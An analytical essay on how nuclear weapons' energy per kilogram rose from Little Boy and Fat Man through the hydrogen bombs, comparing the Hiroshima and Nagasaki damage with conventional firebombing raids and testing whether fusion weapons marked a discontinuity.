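A bomb's energy per kilogram depends on how much material fissions and how much the whole bomb weighs, regardless of how much fissile material it contains. Little Boy contained 64 kilograms of uranium, but only 0.88 kilograms fissioned, or one part in 5,000 of the bomb's total weight of 4,400 kilograms. Its energy per kilogram was therefore 99.98 per cent lower than that of fully fissioned uranium, but still thousands of times that of TNT.

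The same calculation for Fat Man starts at 19 million. Plutonium made up one part in 753 of the bomb's weight, which reduces the figure to about 25,000. About 18 per cent of the plutonium fissioned, so the last step divides by only 5.6 and gives about 4,500.

Fat Man used its fissile material about 13 times as efficiently as Little Boy, but that material made up one-eleventh as large a share of the bomb's weight. These differences nearly cancel, so Fat Man released only about 1.3 times as much energy per kilogram of bomb. Its efficiency required heavy parts around the plutonium. By Wellerstein's figures, the chemical explosives that compressed the plutonium weighed about 2,400 kilograms and the outer case another 1,400, and most of the rest was metal around the core.

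This trade-off suited a project short of fissile material, because Fat Man released more energy than Little Boy from about a tenth as much material. But having less material also limited how much Fat Man's yield could be improved. It would have yielded about 118 kilotons if all its plutonium had fissioned, while Little Boy's 64 kilograms of uranium could in principle have released more than a megaton.

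### Could the first bombs have been feeble?

New technologies often begin no better than the old ones. Grace gives the example of turbojet cars, which can go much faster than piston-engined cars. The first turbojet cars to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster, and they pulled ahead later. Nuclear bombs might have developed the same way, starting with about as much explosive power per kilogram as TNT and improving over the years.

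Grace argues that the critical mass made this impossible. A bomb with less energy per kilogram would need less fissile material, a smaller size or weaker containment. Each of these changes wastes more neutrons, and beyond some point the chain reaction does not start. She is unsure how much weaker the first bombs could have been, but thinks feeble ones were basically ruled out. Smyth had similarly explained in 1945 that Los Alamos could not produce a small-scale explosion from a small amount of material.

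This is correct about the material but does not determine how much energy is released. A lump only slightly above the critical mass can release very little. In May 1946, an accident during an experiment at Los Alamos pushed a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core past the critical point for an instant. The radiation killed the physicist Louis Slotin, but the energy released was only about that of 20 grams of TNT. Frisch and Peierls had also calculated in 1940 that a slow-neutron bomb would be no stronger than ordinary explosive. So weak nuclear explosions are physically possible, and the critical mass by itself cannot explain why nobody started with one.

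Failed tests are another example. North Korea apparently told China that its first test, in 2006, would yield about 4 kilotons, but the test yielded about half a kiloton, according to Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's Design Choices* (2009). The reader who objected to Grace's post mentioned both this test and the Davy Crockett, the small American weapon of the 1960s.

A reply under the post pointed out that Grace probably meant energy per kilogram, and on that measure these examples look much stronger. The Davy Crockett was nearly 300 times as energetic as its own weight of TNT by the lower published figures, and about 870 times by the yield of 20 tons and mass of 23 kilograms in the online encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapon yield*. Theodore Taylor, an American weapon designer whom Wellerstein quotes, put the lowest ratio for any pure fission warhead at 0.0005 kilotons per kilogram, or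 500 times that of TNT. Even a half-kiloton failure like North Korea's would be about 100 times as energetic as its own weight of TNT if the device weighed as much as Fat Man.

A bomb of Fat Man's weight would have to yield less than 5 tons to do no better than TNT. Fissioning a quarter of a gram of its 6,200 grams of plutonium would release that much energy. A week after Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that a Fat Man had about a 6 per cent chance of yielding under 5,000 tons and a 2 per cent chance of yielding under 1,000. He added that the yield should not fall much below 1,000 tons unless some component actually malfunctioned. A yield of 1,000 tons would still be more than 200 times that of the same weight of TNT.

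A weaker bomb, even if possible, would probably not have been easier to build. It would have saved little of the costly plutonium or uranium, and Arms Control Wonk calls 20 kilotons the "easiest" yield to get. A country trying to build a nuclear bomb comparable with conventional ones would have had to do extra work for a worse weapon.

### Costly material and the first laser

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, finds that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first aircraft to fly across it crash-landed in Ireland. He calls the first nuclear weapon the clearest exception he knows of, and he attributes this more to the circumstances of the project than to physics. The builders needed a usable weapon quickly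 and in secret, and they had very little fissile material. Without those pressures, he thinks, they would probably have made at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. He has not checked his patterns rigorously, and he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

On LessWrong, a reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that a weak trial device was neither practical nor desirable, because fissile material was so hard to get and physics fixed the critical mass. Korzekwa answered that a cruder device would probably have had a similar yield but been much larger and heavier. Los Alamos had calculated that a gun-type plutonium bomb would be too long to fit in an aircraft, which was partly why it developed Fat Man's design. The reader replied that Little Boy was already the crude, heavy prototype, and it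 far surpassed every conventional bomb.

Korzekwa answered that Little Boy contained something like a billion dollars' worth of uranium, which gave its designers a strong reason to get it right the first time. The figure is fair as an average cost, since the uranium plants had cost about that much and had made enough for one bomb.

He contrasts this with the laser, which produces an intense beam of light whose waves stay in step. By his estimate, the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as large as that of nuclear over chemical explosives. The first useful laser was also about as simple as Little Boy. But the very first laser, built in 1960, made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Trying again cost little, so the first attempt did not have to be useful. Theodore Maiman won the race to build it with a design that had less obvious practical value than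 his competitors' designs but was easier to get working. Lasers then improved rapidly, and surgeons were using them on eyes within 18 months.

Los Alamos built no weak trial version, partly because scarce plutonium made a test hard to repeat. The planners also needed information that only a full-scale test could provide, and by February 1944 they already wanted one. According to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum On Test Of Implosion Gadget* (1944), they insisted on an energy release comparable with that of the final weapon because no laboratory could reproduce the temperatures and pressures inside it.

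The laser comparison is also about usefulness, which is different from energy per kilogram. The first laser was useless to surgeons, and a nuclear device too heavy for any aircraft would have been useless to an air force, but it would still have released far more energy per kilogram than TNT. If Los Alamos had built a 44-ton device, ten times as heavy as Little Boy, and it had yielded only 1,000 tons of TNT, it would have released about 23 times the energy of its own weight of TNT. The best chemical explosives of the time released less than twice the energy of their own weight of TNT.

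Grace's conclusion is therefore better supported than her argument for it. Weak nuclear explosions were physically possible, but even a crude, inefficient device would have broken the old trend. The shortage of material and the need to deliver the bomb by aircraft better explain why the first jump was several thousandfold instead of perhaps twentyfold, and why an air force could use the bomb within a month of the first test.

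## Hiroshima and Nagasaki compared with the firebombed cities, 1943 to 1946

Little Boy released about 3,400 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT, but did less than 3,400 times the damage of the same weight of ordinary bombs. By August 1945 British and American bombers had burned large parts of dozens of cities, and the deadliest raids killed roughly as many people as an atomic bomb. The size of the jump in destruction depends on whether one compares area destroyed, deaths, tons of bombs or number of aircraft, and on which earlier raid one uses for comparison.

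Air forces learned during the war that fire destroys a city with fewer bombs than blast does. An incendiary bomb carries a small amount of fuel, such as magnesium or jellied petrol, and the city supplies the rest. On the night of 27–28 July 1943, British bombers started so many fires in Hamburg that they merged into a *firestorm*, in which rising hot air draws in wind from every side and the wind feeds the flames. British bombers caused another in Dresden in February 1945, and American bombers attacked the city over the next two days.

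American crews bombing Japan at first aimed at particular factories from high altitude, with poor results. Ralph (2006) argues in *Improvised Destruction* that the change to burning whole residential districts was improvised, though other historians see months of planning behind it. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, needed quick results to justify the B-29 bomber, which had cost about $3 billion to develop. He left the method to Curtis LeMay, his commander in the Mariana Islands. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, LeMay's bombers set fire to a crowded part of Tokyo, destroying about 267,000 buildings and leaving a million people homeless.

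The table compares these raids with the atomic attacks. Tons are American short tons (907 kilograms), a square mile is about 2.6 square kilometres, and the German figures are rounded.

| Attack | Aircraft | Tons of bombs | Square miles destroyed | Deaths | Deaths per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 24 July to 3 August 1943 | about 2,600 | about 9,700 | 10–12 | 34,000–43,000 | 2,800–4,300 |
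| Dresden, 13–15 February 1945 | about 1,300 | about 4,300 | 2.5–6 | up to 25,000 | up to 4,200–10,000 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 279 | 1,665 | 15.8 | 84,000–100,000 | 5,300–6,300 |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 1 | 5 | 4.7 | 60,000–140,000 | 13,000–30,000 |
| Nagasaki, 9 August 1945 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 34,000–80,000 | 19,000–44,000 |

The Hamburg row covers four British night raids, so many aircraft appear in its total more than once, and most of the deaths came on the night of the firestorm. The figure for Dresden's damaged area depends on whether one includes only the burnt-out centre or all the badly damaged districts. Ralph gives 325 bombers for Tokyo, probably the number that took off, but 279 reached the city. Other aircraft accompanied each atomic bomber to take measurements and photographs.

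Tokyo lost more than three times as much area as Hiroshima. Its death toll falls between the low and high estimates for Hiroshima. The atomic attacks differ most clearly from the firebombing raids in the number of aircraft used and in deaths per square mile.

### Why the death counts differ

Nobody could count the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings*, a 1946 study by the US Strategic Bombing Survey, lists several reasons. Fires burned some bodies beyond recognition, and relief workers cremated many others together in the first week. Some people left the cities and then died or recovered without any record. No one knew how many people had been in the cities before the attacks, because official evacuations and fear of air raids had driven many away.

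The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, which the Secretary of War set up in 1944 under civilian directors to study the results of bombing, gave differing estimates of the number of dead at Hiroshima. Its study of the atomic attacks puts the number at 70,000 to 80,000, while its *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) puts it at 60,000 to 70,000.

The British Mission to Japan, which also inspected the two cities, estimated from population records that 34,000 people died in Nagasaki. It got 37,000 by applying a table of death rates to the distribution of the population, and noted that medical authorities were using 40,000. The mission took this agreement as reasonable confirmation of its table. The agreement is weaker evidence for the total death toll, because all three estimates could have missed the same people.

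The higher figures come mainly from Japanese work in the 1970s, which estimated about 140,000 deaths at Hiroshima and 70,000 at Nagasaki by the end of 1945. The researchers tried to allow for soldiers, Korean labourers and commuters, whom earlier counts had probably missed. According to Warbird Forum, a personal website on military history, the survivors' health foundation RERF gives 90,000 to 140,000 for Hiroshima. The site's author complains that RERF does not explain where this range comes from.

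Much of the disagreement over the death toll comes from different estimates of how many people were in Hiroshima that morning. The Survey assumed 245,000, RERF assumes 310,000, and a Hiroshima peace website gives 350,000. The midpoint of the Survey's higher range is 75,000 deaths, or about 31 per cent of 245,000. The same percentage of 350,000 is about 107,000, so the assumed population accounts for about half the difference between 75,000 and 140,000.

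The death toll also depends on the cut-off date. History Hit's *How Many People Died in the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Bombings?* mentions a 1998 study that found 202,118 registered deaths from the Hiroshima bomb. That total includes people who died decades later, and it is hard to tell how many of them would have died by then anyway. Deaths to the end of 1945 are the better figure to compare with Tokyo or Hamburg.

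The death tolls from firebombing are also estimates. The Survey counted 83,600 killed and missing in Tokyo. Ralph gives about 100,000 and says he used figures from the middle of the published range. In 1945, German propaganda claimed about 200,000 deaths in Dresden by adding a zero to an official count. A commission of historians appointed by the city concluded in 2010 that at most 25,000 people had died.

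### How many bombers one atomic bomb replaced

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that causing the same damage, deaths and injuries at Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons: 1,200 tons of incendiaries, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of anti-personnel fragmentation bombs. Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons. The Survey assumed similar conditions over the target and the average bombing accuracy of the last three months of the war.

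By this estimate, one bomber carrying an atomic bomb did as much damage as 220 bombers carrying ordinary bombs would have done at Hiroshima, and 125 at Nagasaki. The gain per ton of bombs was about twice as large, because each atomic bomb weighed about five tons and the Survey allowed nearly ten tons of ordinary bombs per aircraft. Dividing the 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs estimated for Hiroshima by Little Boy's 4.85 short tons gives a factor of about 430. The factor for Nagasaki is about 230.

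These figures are based on a hypothetical raid, but the comparison can also be made with real raids. The Tokyo raid was the most effective incendiary attack of the war. The average American raid on a Japanese city used 173 bombers carrying 1,129 tons of bombs and destroyed 1.8 square miles, the same area that one bomber destroyed at Nagasaki.

| Measure | Hiroshima | Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram, compared with TNT | 3,400 | 4,500 |
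| Damage per ton, compared with the Survey's hypothetical raid | 430 | 230 |
| Damage per bomber, compared with the Survey's hypothetical raid | 220 | 125 |
| Area per ton, compared with an average raid on a Japanese city | 610 | 220 |
| Area per bomber, compared with an average raid on a Japanese city | 450 | 170 |
| Area per ton, compared with the Tokyo raid | 100 | 37 |
| Area per bomber, compared with the Tokyo raid | 83 | 32 |

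The Survey concluded that the atomic bomb had raised the destructive power of a single bomber by 50 to 250 times, depending on the target. This range is reasonable, though the figure for Nagasaki would fall below it if compared with raids as destructive as Tokyo's, and the figure for Hiroshima would be above it if compared with average raids.

How much more destructive the atomic bomb appears than conventional bombing depends heavily on which raids it is compared with. In the year before the atomic attack, 136 aircraft dropped 343 tons of bombs on Nagasaki in five small raids, destroying or badly damaging 276 residential buildings. The atomic bomb destroyed or badly damaged nearly 20,000 homes, almost 10,000 times as many per aircraft. But the earlier raids are a poor standard, because the most effective of them hit the shipyards and the steelworks, and nobody had tried to burn the city down.

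Before 1945, damage per ton of bombs also varied more than the energy in each kilogram of explosive. The Tokyo raid destroyed eight or nine times as much area per ton as the Hamburg raids had twenty months earlier, although its bombs were also conventional. Most of that gain came from Tokyo's wooden houses, which burned more easily than German brick, and from a strong wind that night. The average raid on Japan destroyed only slightly more area per ton than the Hamburg raids.

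### Why the damage rose less than the energy

A bomb's blast energy spreads through a volume of air, while a city's buildings cover an area. A bomb with eight times the yield can produce enough pressure to knock down a house throughout eight times the volume. A sphere with eight times the volume has twice the radius, so it covers only four times as much ground.

In general, if *Y* is the yield, *r* the distance at which the blast has fallen to a given pressure, and *A* the area inside that distance, then

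$$r \propto Y^{1/3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \propto r^2 \propto Y^{2/3}$$

Compared with a bomb that releases the energy of one ton of TNT, the Hiroshima bomb covered an area larger by a factor of

$$15{,}000^{2/3} \approx 24.7^2 \approx 608$$

The same energy from 15,000 one-ton explosions, spaced so that they did not overlap, would have covered 15,000 times the area of one. The single explosion therefore covered only about one twenty-fifth of that total area. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), an early book on atomic strategy from Yale University, uses the same rule to explain why one bomb of 20,000 tons does much less damage than 20,000 tons of TNT in bombs of one or two tons each. It adds that the air above the target absorbs much of the blast.

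When President Truman announced the Hiroshima attack, he said the bomb had more than 2,000 times the blast power of the British Grand Slam. By the two-thirds rule, 2,000 times the energy damages only about 160 times the area.

The rule explains most of the gap between energy and damage. Dividing Little Boy's 3,400 by 25 gives about 140, the expected gain in area per kilogram over bare one-ton charges of TNT. A typical American high-explosive bomb was about half steel by weight, which doubles the expected gain to about 280. The Survey's equivalent raid implies a gain of 430, but that includes the 500 tons of fragmentation bombs needed to match the deaths and injuries. Without them, the gain in physical damage is about 330. This is close to 280 partly by luck, because the formula does not account for ordinary bombs missing and overlapping, and three-quarters of the remaining tonnage was incendiary,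 which would have done its damage mainly by fire.

The two-thirds rule is also only approximate for blast. At Nagasaki, brick buildings suffered structural damage out to an average of about 6,000 feet, compared with 110 feet for a one-ton bomb on the ground. The area damaged at Nagasaki was therefore about 3,000 times as large. For a yield of 21,000 tons, the rule gives a ratio of about 800, or 1,200 if half the ordinary bomb's weight was steel.

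The atomic blast did more damage than the rule predicts because it lasted longer. The blast from high explosive pushes on a wall for a few thousandths of a second and tends to punch a hole in it. The blast at Nagasaki lasted about a second, long enough to tip over buildings that would have survived the same pressure for a shorter time. The peak pressure was not especially high, because both atomic bombs exploded more than 1,600 feet up to spread the damage. Within about 18 feet, a 100-pound bomb exploding on the ground produces a higher pressure than the atomic bombs produced anywhere in either city.

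### What the formula leaves out

Heat from the flash weakens with the square of the distance, ignoring what the air absorbs. The area that receives a given amount of heat therefore grows in direct proportion to yield, so fire does not follow the two-thirds rule. At Hiroshima the flash could cause third-degree burns a mile away, but most of the fires started in other ways, chiefly when collapsing houses overturned charcoal stoves. The fires merged into a firestorm with winds of 30 to 40 miles an hour, which burned out 4.4 square miles.

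Energy per kilogram of bomb is a poor guide to what an incendiary raid can do, because how far the fire spreads depends more on the city than on the bomb. Burning wood releases more energy per kilogram than TNT, and Tokyo contained far more wood, by weight, than the explosives a bomber fleet could carry. With that fuel, 1,665 tons of incendiaries burned more than three times the area destroyed at Hiroshima by a bomb with a yield of 15,000 tons of TNT.

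The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb but destroyed a smaller area because of the terrain. Hiroshima stands on a flat river delta, and its bomb exploded near the centre. The Nagasaki bomb exploded over a valley, and the hills on either side protected most of the city. Reinforced concrete failed up to 2,000 feet from the point below the explosion at Nagasaki, compared with 700 feet at Hiroshima. J. Robert Oppenheimer, quoted by Brodie and colleagues, said the Nagasaki bomb would have destroyed ten square miles or a bit more if there had been that much city within reach. Matching the Nagasaki bomb on open ground would have taken about 2,700 tons of ordinary bombs instead of 1,200.

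The number of deaths in a raid depends on how many people are in the area, so the British Mission to Japan preferred casualty rates that correct for the distribution of the population. A rough correction makes the difference between the atomic and incendiary raids much larger. The Survey estimated that Hiroshima had about 35,000 people per square mile, Nagasaki 65,000 and the burned part of Tokyo 130,000. Dividing the Survey's deaths per square mile by these densities gives death rates of over 40 per cent for Hiroshima, about 30 per cent for Nagasaki and 4 per cent for Tokyo. The atomic rates somewhat overstate the risk inside the destroyed areas, because some victims died outside them. Still, people in the devastated part of Hiroshima were probably close to ten times as likely to die as people in the devastated part of Tokyo.

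One reason is surprise. The Tokyo raid went on for hours, and many people could run from the fire. A single raid on Yokohama, which had 900,000 people, destroyed 47 per cent of the city in less than an hour and killed fewer than 5,000. At Hiroshima the all-clear had sounded 45 minutes before the explosion, and residents had stopped worrying about small groups of aircraft. The American atomic bomber unit had flown small formations over Japan in July partly to accustom people to the sight, according to the official history edited by Craven and Cate, *The Army Air Forces in World War II* (1953). At Nagasaki the raid signal came seven minutes after the bomb. Only about 400 people were in the tunnel shelters, which had room for tens of thousands, and almost everyone away from the entrances survived.

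Radiation killed some people who had survived the blast and fire. An American colonel told the Senate that it caused 7 or 8 per cent of the deaths, but most medical investigators who had worked in the two cities thought the share was at least 15 to 20 per cent. Radiation affected 95 per cent of the survivors whom investigators traced from within 3,000 feet of the explosion. The first symptoms often appeared a week or more later. Even by the higher estimate, burns, injuries from falling buildings and other familiar causes accounted for most deaths.

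The choice of targets favoured the atomic bomb, because an intact city has more to destroy than one that incendiaries have already burned. Craven and Cate report that the planners wanted cities that earlier raids had left relatively untouched, partly so that they could measure the bomb's effects. The planners then ordered LeMay to leave those cities alone. But Nagasaki was a late addition to the list, and its hills made it a poor target.

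### Officers, Brodie and Blackett

Almost immediately, some American air officers played down the bomb, telling reporters that two days of routine bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. They may have said this partly because the air forces wanted independence from the army, and the campaign against Japan was one of their best arguments for it. But the comparison was fair for physical damage, and other evidence supported it. Trains were running through Hiroshima two days after the attack. The big factories on the outskirts, which made about three-quarters of the city's industrial output, were almost undamaged and could have been working normally within 30 days.

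Bernard Brodie, who wrote the military chapters of *The Absolute Weapon*, accepted the officers' claim but replied that it missed the point. He assumed that an ordinary attack would take at least 500 bomber flights. If each flight carried an atomic bomb, they could destroy 500 cities the size of Hiroshima in the same two days. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey later put the figure at 220 bombers, which would reduce the number of cities but not undermine his argument. The Survey also calculated that, with enough atomic bombs, the B-29s in the Marianas could have destroyed every Japanese city of more than 30,000 people in a single day.

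Brodie also argued that atomic bombs would make ordinary air defence useless. Germany fired V-1 flying bombs at London for eighty days in 1944, and about 2,300 hit the city without stopping its essential services. On the best day for the defenders, 28 August, they shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England. That was an excellent result against ordinary explosives, but it would have been a catastrophe if the four that got through had been atomic bombs. Earlier defences had worked because a city could survive the bombs that got through. Brodie also thought that making atomic bombs more powerful would matter much less than the step from ordinary explosives had, since one Nagasaki bomb was already enough for a small or medium-sized city.

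The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett argued the opposite in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948). He had analysed military operations scientifically during the war and doubted that bombing cities had done as much as its supporters claimed. He converted atomic bombs into equivalent tonnages of ordinary bombs and compared these with the bombing Germany had endured. German arms production had kept rising until the summer of 1944 despite that bombing. Blackett concluded that a large continental country such as the Soviet Union could survive many atomic bombs, and that an atomic air attack was unlikely to decide a war by itself in the next few years.

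The Survey's figures show why this was a serious argument in 1948. The Allies dropped about 1.36 million tons of bombs on Germany. If each atomic bomb is counted as 2,100 tons of conventional bombs, matching that total would have taken about 650 atomic bombs, and the United States had around 50. Without hundreds of atomic bombs, even an air force with hundreds of suitable bombers could not have done what Brodie described.

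But equivalent tonnage doesn't measure how quickly the damage is done. The 1.36 million tons dropped on Germany fell over more than five years, and between raids the Germans repaired factories, moved machinery and evacuated people. They could have done none of this if the same damage had come in a few days, and neighbouring cities could not have sent help if they had been burning too. Brodie was therefore right about what the weapon would do to war once it was plentiful, which, as Blackett pointed out, it was not yet.

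The Survey wrote in 1946 that the capacity to destroy was beyond question, given control of the air and an adequate supply of atomic bombs. Craven and Cate wrote that gunpowder took a century to revolutionise war and the aeroplane a generation, while the atomic bomb threatened to do it overnight. The energy per kilogram did jump that suddenly, but the United States needed about five more years to build enough bombs to destroy a large country's cities in one campaign. Its stockpile reached about 300 in 1950.

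## Fusion weapons and the end of the rise, 1946 to the present

All the bombs in the American stockpile of 1950 were fission weapons. Ten years later the United States had a *thermonuclear weapon*, or hydrogen bomb, that released about 1,100 times as much energy per kilogram as Fat Man. Thermonuclear weapons use a fission explosion to start fusion. Wellerstein (2021) reports in *An unearthly spectacle* that Los Alamos was already doing calculations for fusion bombs of 100 megatons in October 1944, nine months before the Trinity test, but the laboratory did not find a workable design until 1951. The first full test, Ivy Mike, took place in the Marshall Islands on 1 November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

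The table follows the yield-to-weight ratio since 1945.

| Weapon | Year | Yield (kilotons) | Weight (kg) | Ratio (kt/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat Man | 1945 | 21 | 4,670 | 0.0045 |
| Ivy King, largest pure fission test | 1952 | 500 | 3,900 | 0.13 |
| Ivy Mike, first full fusion test | 1952 | 10,400 | 74,400 | 0.14 |
| Castle Bravo, test | 1954 | 15,000 | 10,700 | 1.4 |
| Mark 17, among the first deployed hydrogen bombs | 1954 | 15,000–20,000 | 19,000 | 0.8–1.0 |
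| Mark 15 | 1955 | 3,800 | over 3,200 | up to 1.2 |
| Mark 21 | 1956 | 19,000 | 8,000 | 2.4 |
| B41 | 1960 | 23,000 or 25,000 | 4,840 | 4.8 or 5.2 |
| Tsar Bomba, as tested | 1961 | 50,000 | 27,000 | 1.9 |
| Tsar Bomba, full design | 1961 | 100,000 | 27,000 | 3.7 |
| B53 | 1962 | 9,000 | 4,000 | 2.2 |
| W76, submarine missile warhead | 1978 | 100 | 164 | 0.6 |
| B83 | 1983 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1.1 |

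The weights of the early hydrogen bombs come mostly from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on weapon history. Wellerstein used the same site for his survey of American weapons. He took the lowest weight and the highest yield listed for each model, so his yield-to-weight ratios are upper estimates.

Several of these figures are uncertain. A congressman revealed the B41's yield of about 25 megatons in October 1961 to reassure the public just before the Soviet Union tested Tsar Bomba. A 1963 intelligence briefing, which officials may have declassified by mistake, mentions bombs of 23 megatons instead. The United States never tested the B41 at full yield. The government declassified the B53's yield only in November 2014, according to a Federation of American Scientists list, by which time the bomb no longer existed. For Tsar Bomba, American officials announced up to 58 megatons and the CIA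 guessed it might be 63, but Wellerstein finds that the Soviets settled on 50.

Weights are also unreliable. A reader of Wellerstein's survey cites a Soviet intelligence figure of 92 kilograms for the W76, which would raise its ratio from 0.6 to 1.1. These uncertainties are all small compared with a rise of more than a thousandfold.

### Why fusion raised the ratio

A kilogram of fusion fuel releases about 50 kilotons, roughly three times as much as a kilogram of fission fuel, and this difference explains a small part of the rise. Far more came from increasing the share of the bomb that reacts. In Fat Man, about 1.1 of the bomb's 4,670 kilograms fissioned, or one part in 4,200. To reach 5.2 kilotons per kilogram, the B41 must have fissioned or fused at least a tenth of its weight, and close to a third if nearly all the energy came from fission.

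A fission bomb cannot contain much more than a few critical masses, because a larger amount would be hard to keep from starting a chain reaction too early. Fusion fuel has no critical mass and does not react until it is heated to many millions of degrees, so designers can add as much as they like. As they add more, the fission bomb that starts the reaction becomes a smaller part of the total weight, which is one reason the weapons with the most explosive power per kilogram have high yields.

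In 1949, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi advised the government against building the hydrogen bomb, warning that there was "no inherent limit" to its destructive power (quoted in Wellerstein 2012, *In Search of a Bigger Boom*). In July 1954, Edward Teller proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb to a secret government committee, whose members were shocked. At the best yield-to-weight ratio anyone has achieved, it would have weighed about 1,700 tons.

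Fusion also produces very fast neutrons, which can split the cheap and common uranium-238. In most thermonuclear weapons, at least half the yield comes from this last round of fission. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist in charge of designing Tsar Bomba, had its uranium-238 replaced with lead for the test, which halved the yield from 100 megatons to 50 and greatly reduced the fallout. The B41 also came in a version with lead, which yielded about 10 megatons instead of 25. The 25-megaton B41, the bomb with the highest yield per kilogram, therefore got most of its energy from fission made possible by fusion.

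### Doubling every eighteen months

The ratio rose from 0.0045 for Fat Man to about 5.2 for the B41 in fifteen years, a factor of roughly 1,100. That is ten doublings, or one every 18 months. Using 23 megatons for the B41 changes the doubling time by only a few days.

On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors, this rise is nearly as tall as the jump of 1945. Fat Man released about 2,500 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical explosive before it, which is a little over eleven doublings. On an ordinary scale, however, the 1945 jump is less than a thousandth of the height of the B41's point on the graph.

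Almost half of the rise after 1945, measured in doublings, came before fusion contributed anything. The first improvements were small. The Mark 4, which succeeded Fat Man, weighed the same and yielded more, but its ratio was still below 0.01. In November 1952 the Ivy King bomb reached a ratio of 0.13, about 28 times Fat Man's, by fissioning roughly half of its approximately 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. This was close to the limit for pure fission. Theodore Taylor, who designed weapons at Los Alamos from 1949 to 1956, later put the highest ratio for a pure fission warhead at about 0.1.

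Ivy Mike exploded two weeks before Ivy King and released twenty times as much energy, but hardly more per kilogram. The hydrogen bomb therefore started out about level with the best fission bomb by that measure. Ivy Mike's fuel was liquid deuterium, which has to stay extremely cold, and the device with its refrigeration equipment weighed 74 tonnes, too much for any aircraft to carry.

The sudden gain came sixteen months later with the Castle Bravo device, which used solid lithium deuteride, a fuel that needs no refrigeration, and weighed about a seventh as much as Ivy Mike. It yielded 15 megatons, when its designers had expected about 6. Together, the lower weight and higher yield raised the explosive yield per kilogram tenfold. The unexpected yield accounts for a factor of 2.5 of that increase. The larger explosion also spread fallout that forced the evacuation of inhabited atolls downwind.

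### Was fusion a second discontinuity?

AI Impacts has not answered this question, because its study of explosives tested only Fat Man for a discontinuity. Its method can be applied to the figures above, but the answer depends mainly on which earlier trend is used for comparison.

Measured against the thousand years of chemical explosives, a further factor of 1,100 is worth more than 6,000 years of progress. This is a poor comparison, because anyone making a forecast in 1952 would have known that explosives had just entered a period of very rapid improvement. The better baseline is the trend from Fat Man to Ivy Mike, which covers 7.2 years. Castle Bravo came 1.3 years after that, so the formula for the size of a jump gives

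$$7.2 \times \frac{\ln(1.4/0.14)}{\ln(0.14/0.0045)} - 1.3 \approx 3.5\ \text{years}$$

This is well short of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts (2019) set. The pace was also steady over longer periods, with the best ratio doubling about every 18 months both from Fat Man to Ivy King and from Ivy King to the B41. On these figures, fusion continued the fast trend after fission had reached its limit.

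That conclusion relies heavily on one bomb design from 1952. Neither Ivy King nor Ivy Mike was a weapon in service. If we exclude them and assume that the best bomb in service before 1954 was the Mark 4 of 1949, with a ratio of at most 0.01, then the Mark 17 raised the ratio a hundredfold in about five years, after it had only doubled in the previous four. The same formula then gives 18 years, which counts as a moderate discontinuity. That figure is too high because better fission bombs were in service by 1953, but it shows that the result is sensitive to which bombs are counted.

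A dated list of the yield and weight of every model that entered service between 1948 and 1955 would show whether fusion weapons were a discontinuity or fast continuous progress. They were continuous progress if the best fission bombs climbed steadily towards 0.1, and a discontinuity if those bombs stayed near 0.01 until the hydrogen bomb arrived. Even then, the discontinuity would be hundreds of times smaller than that of 1945, measured in years of prior progress.

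Fusion looks more abrupt in total energy. The largest explosion before Ivy Mike was an American test of 225 kilotons in May 1951, and Ivy Mike was 46 times as large. At the rate of growth since 1945, that increase would have taken about eight years, which is slightly under the threshold. Ivy Mike was almost no advance per kilogram, whereas the first fission bomb was a huge advance per kilogram and a much smaller one in total energy.

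### Taylor's limit

No deployed weapon is known to have exceeded the B41's yield per kilogram. The W56, a warhead for the Minuteman missile, came closest, at about 5.0 kilotons per kilogram by published figures. Unlike the B41, it was tested at full yield, in 1962, so the evidence for a ratio of about 5 does not depend on a politician's remark. Wellerstein's survey covers only American weapons in detail, and the Soviet record is less clear. The Soviet Union built a warhead of up to 25 megatons for its SS-18 missile, but the warhead would have matched the B41 only if it weighed less than five tonnes.

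Taylor wrote in 1987 that strategic warheads had reached about 6 kilotons per kilogram, against theoretical limits of 17 for fission and 50 for fusion. He thought American weapons had probably come close to the practical limit, mainly because a weapon blows itself apart before all its fuel can react. His opinion carries weight because, according to Time's *A Third Generation of Nukes*, he became deputy director of the Pentagon's nuclear weapons agency after his years at Los Alamos, so he would have known about later designs. But he could publish only what the government allowed, and he gave no calculation.

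American laboratories had earlier claimed that they could do much better.

| Date | Proposal | Yield (megatons) | Weight (kg) | Ratio (kt/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Livermore laboratory's offers to the air force | 45 or 60 | 10,000 or 11,300 | 4.5 or 5.3 |
| October 1961 | Atomic Energy Commission's estimate | 100 | 13,600 | 7.4 |
| 1962 | Estimate after a new series of tests | 50 | 4,500 | 11 |
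| April 1963 | Enlarged B41 to fit a B-52 bomber | 50, perhaps 65 | 15,900 | 3.1, perhaps 4.1 |

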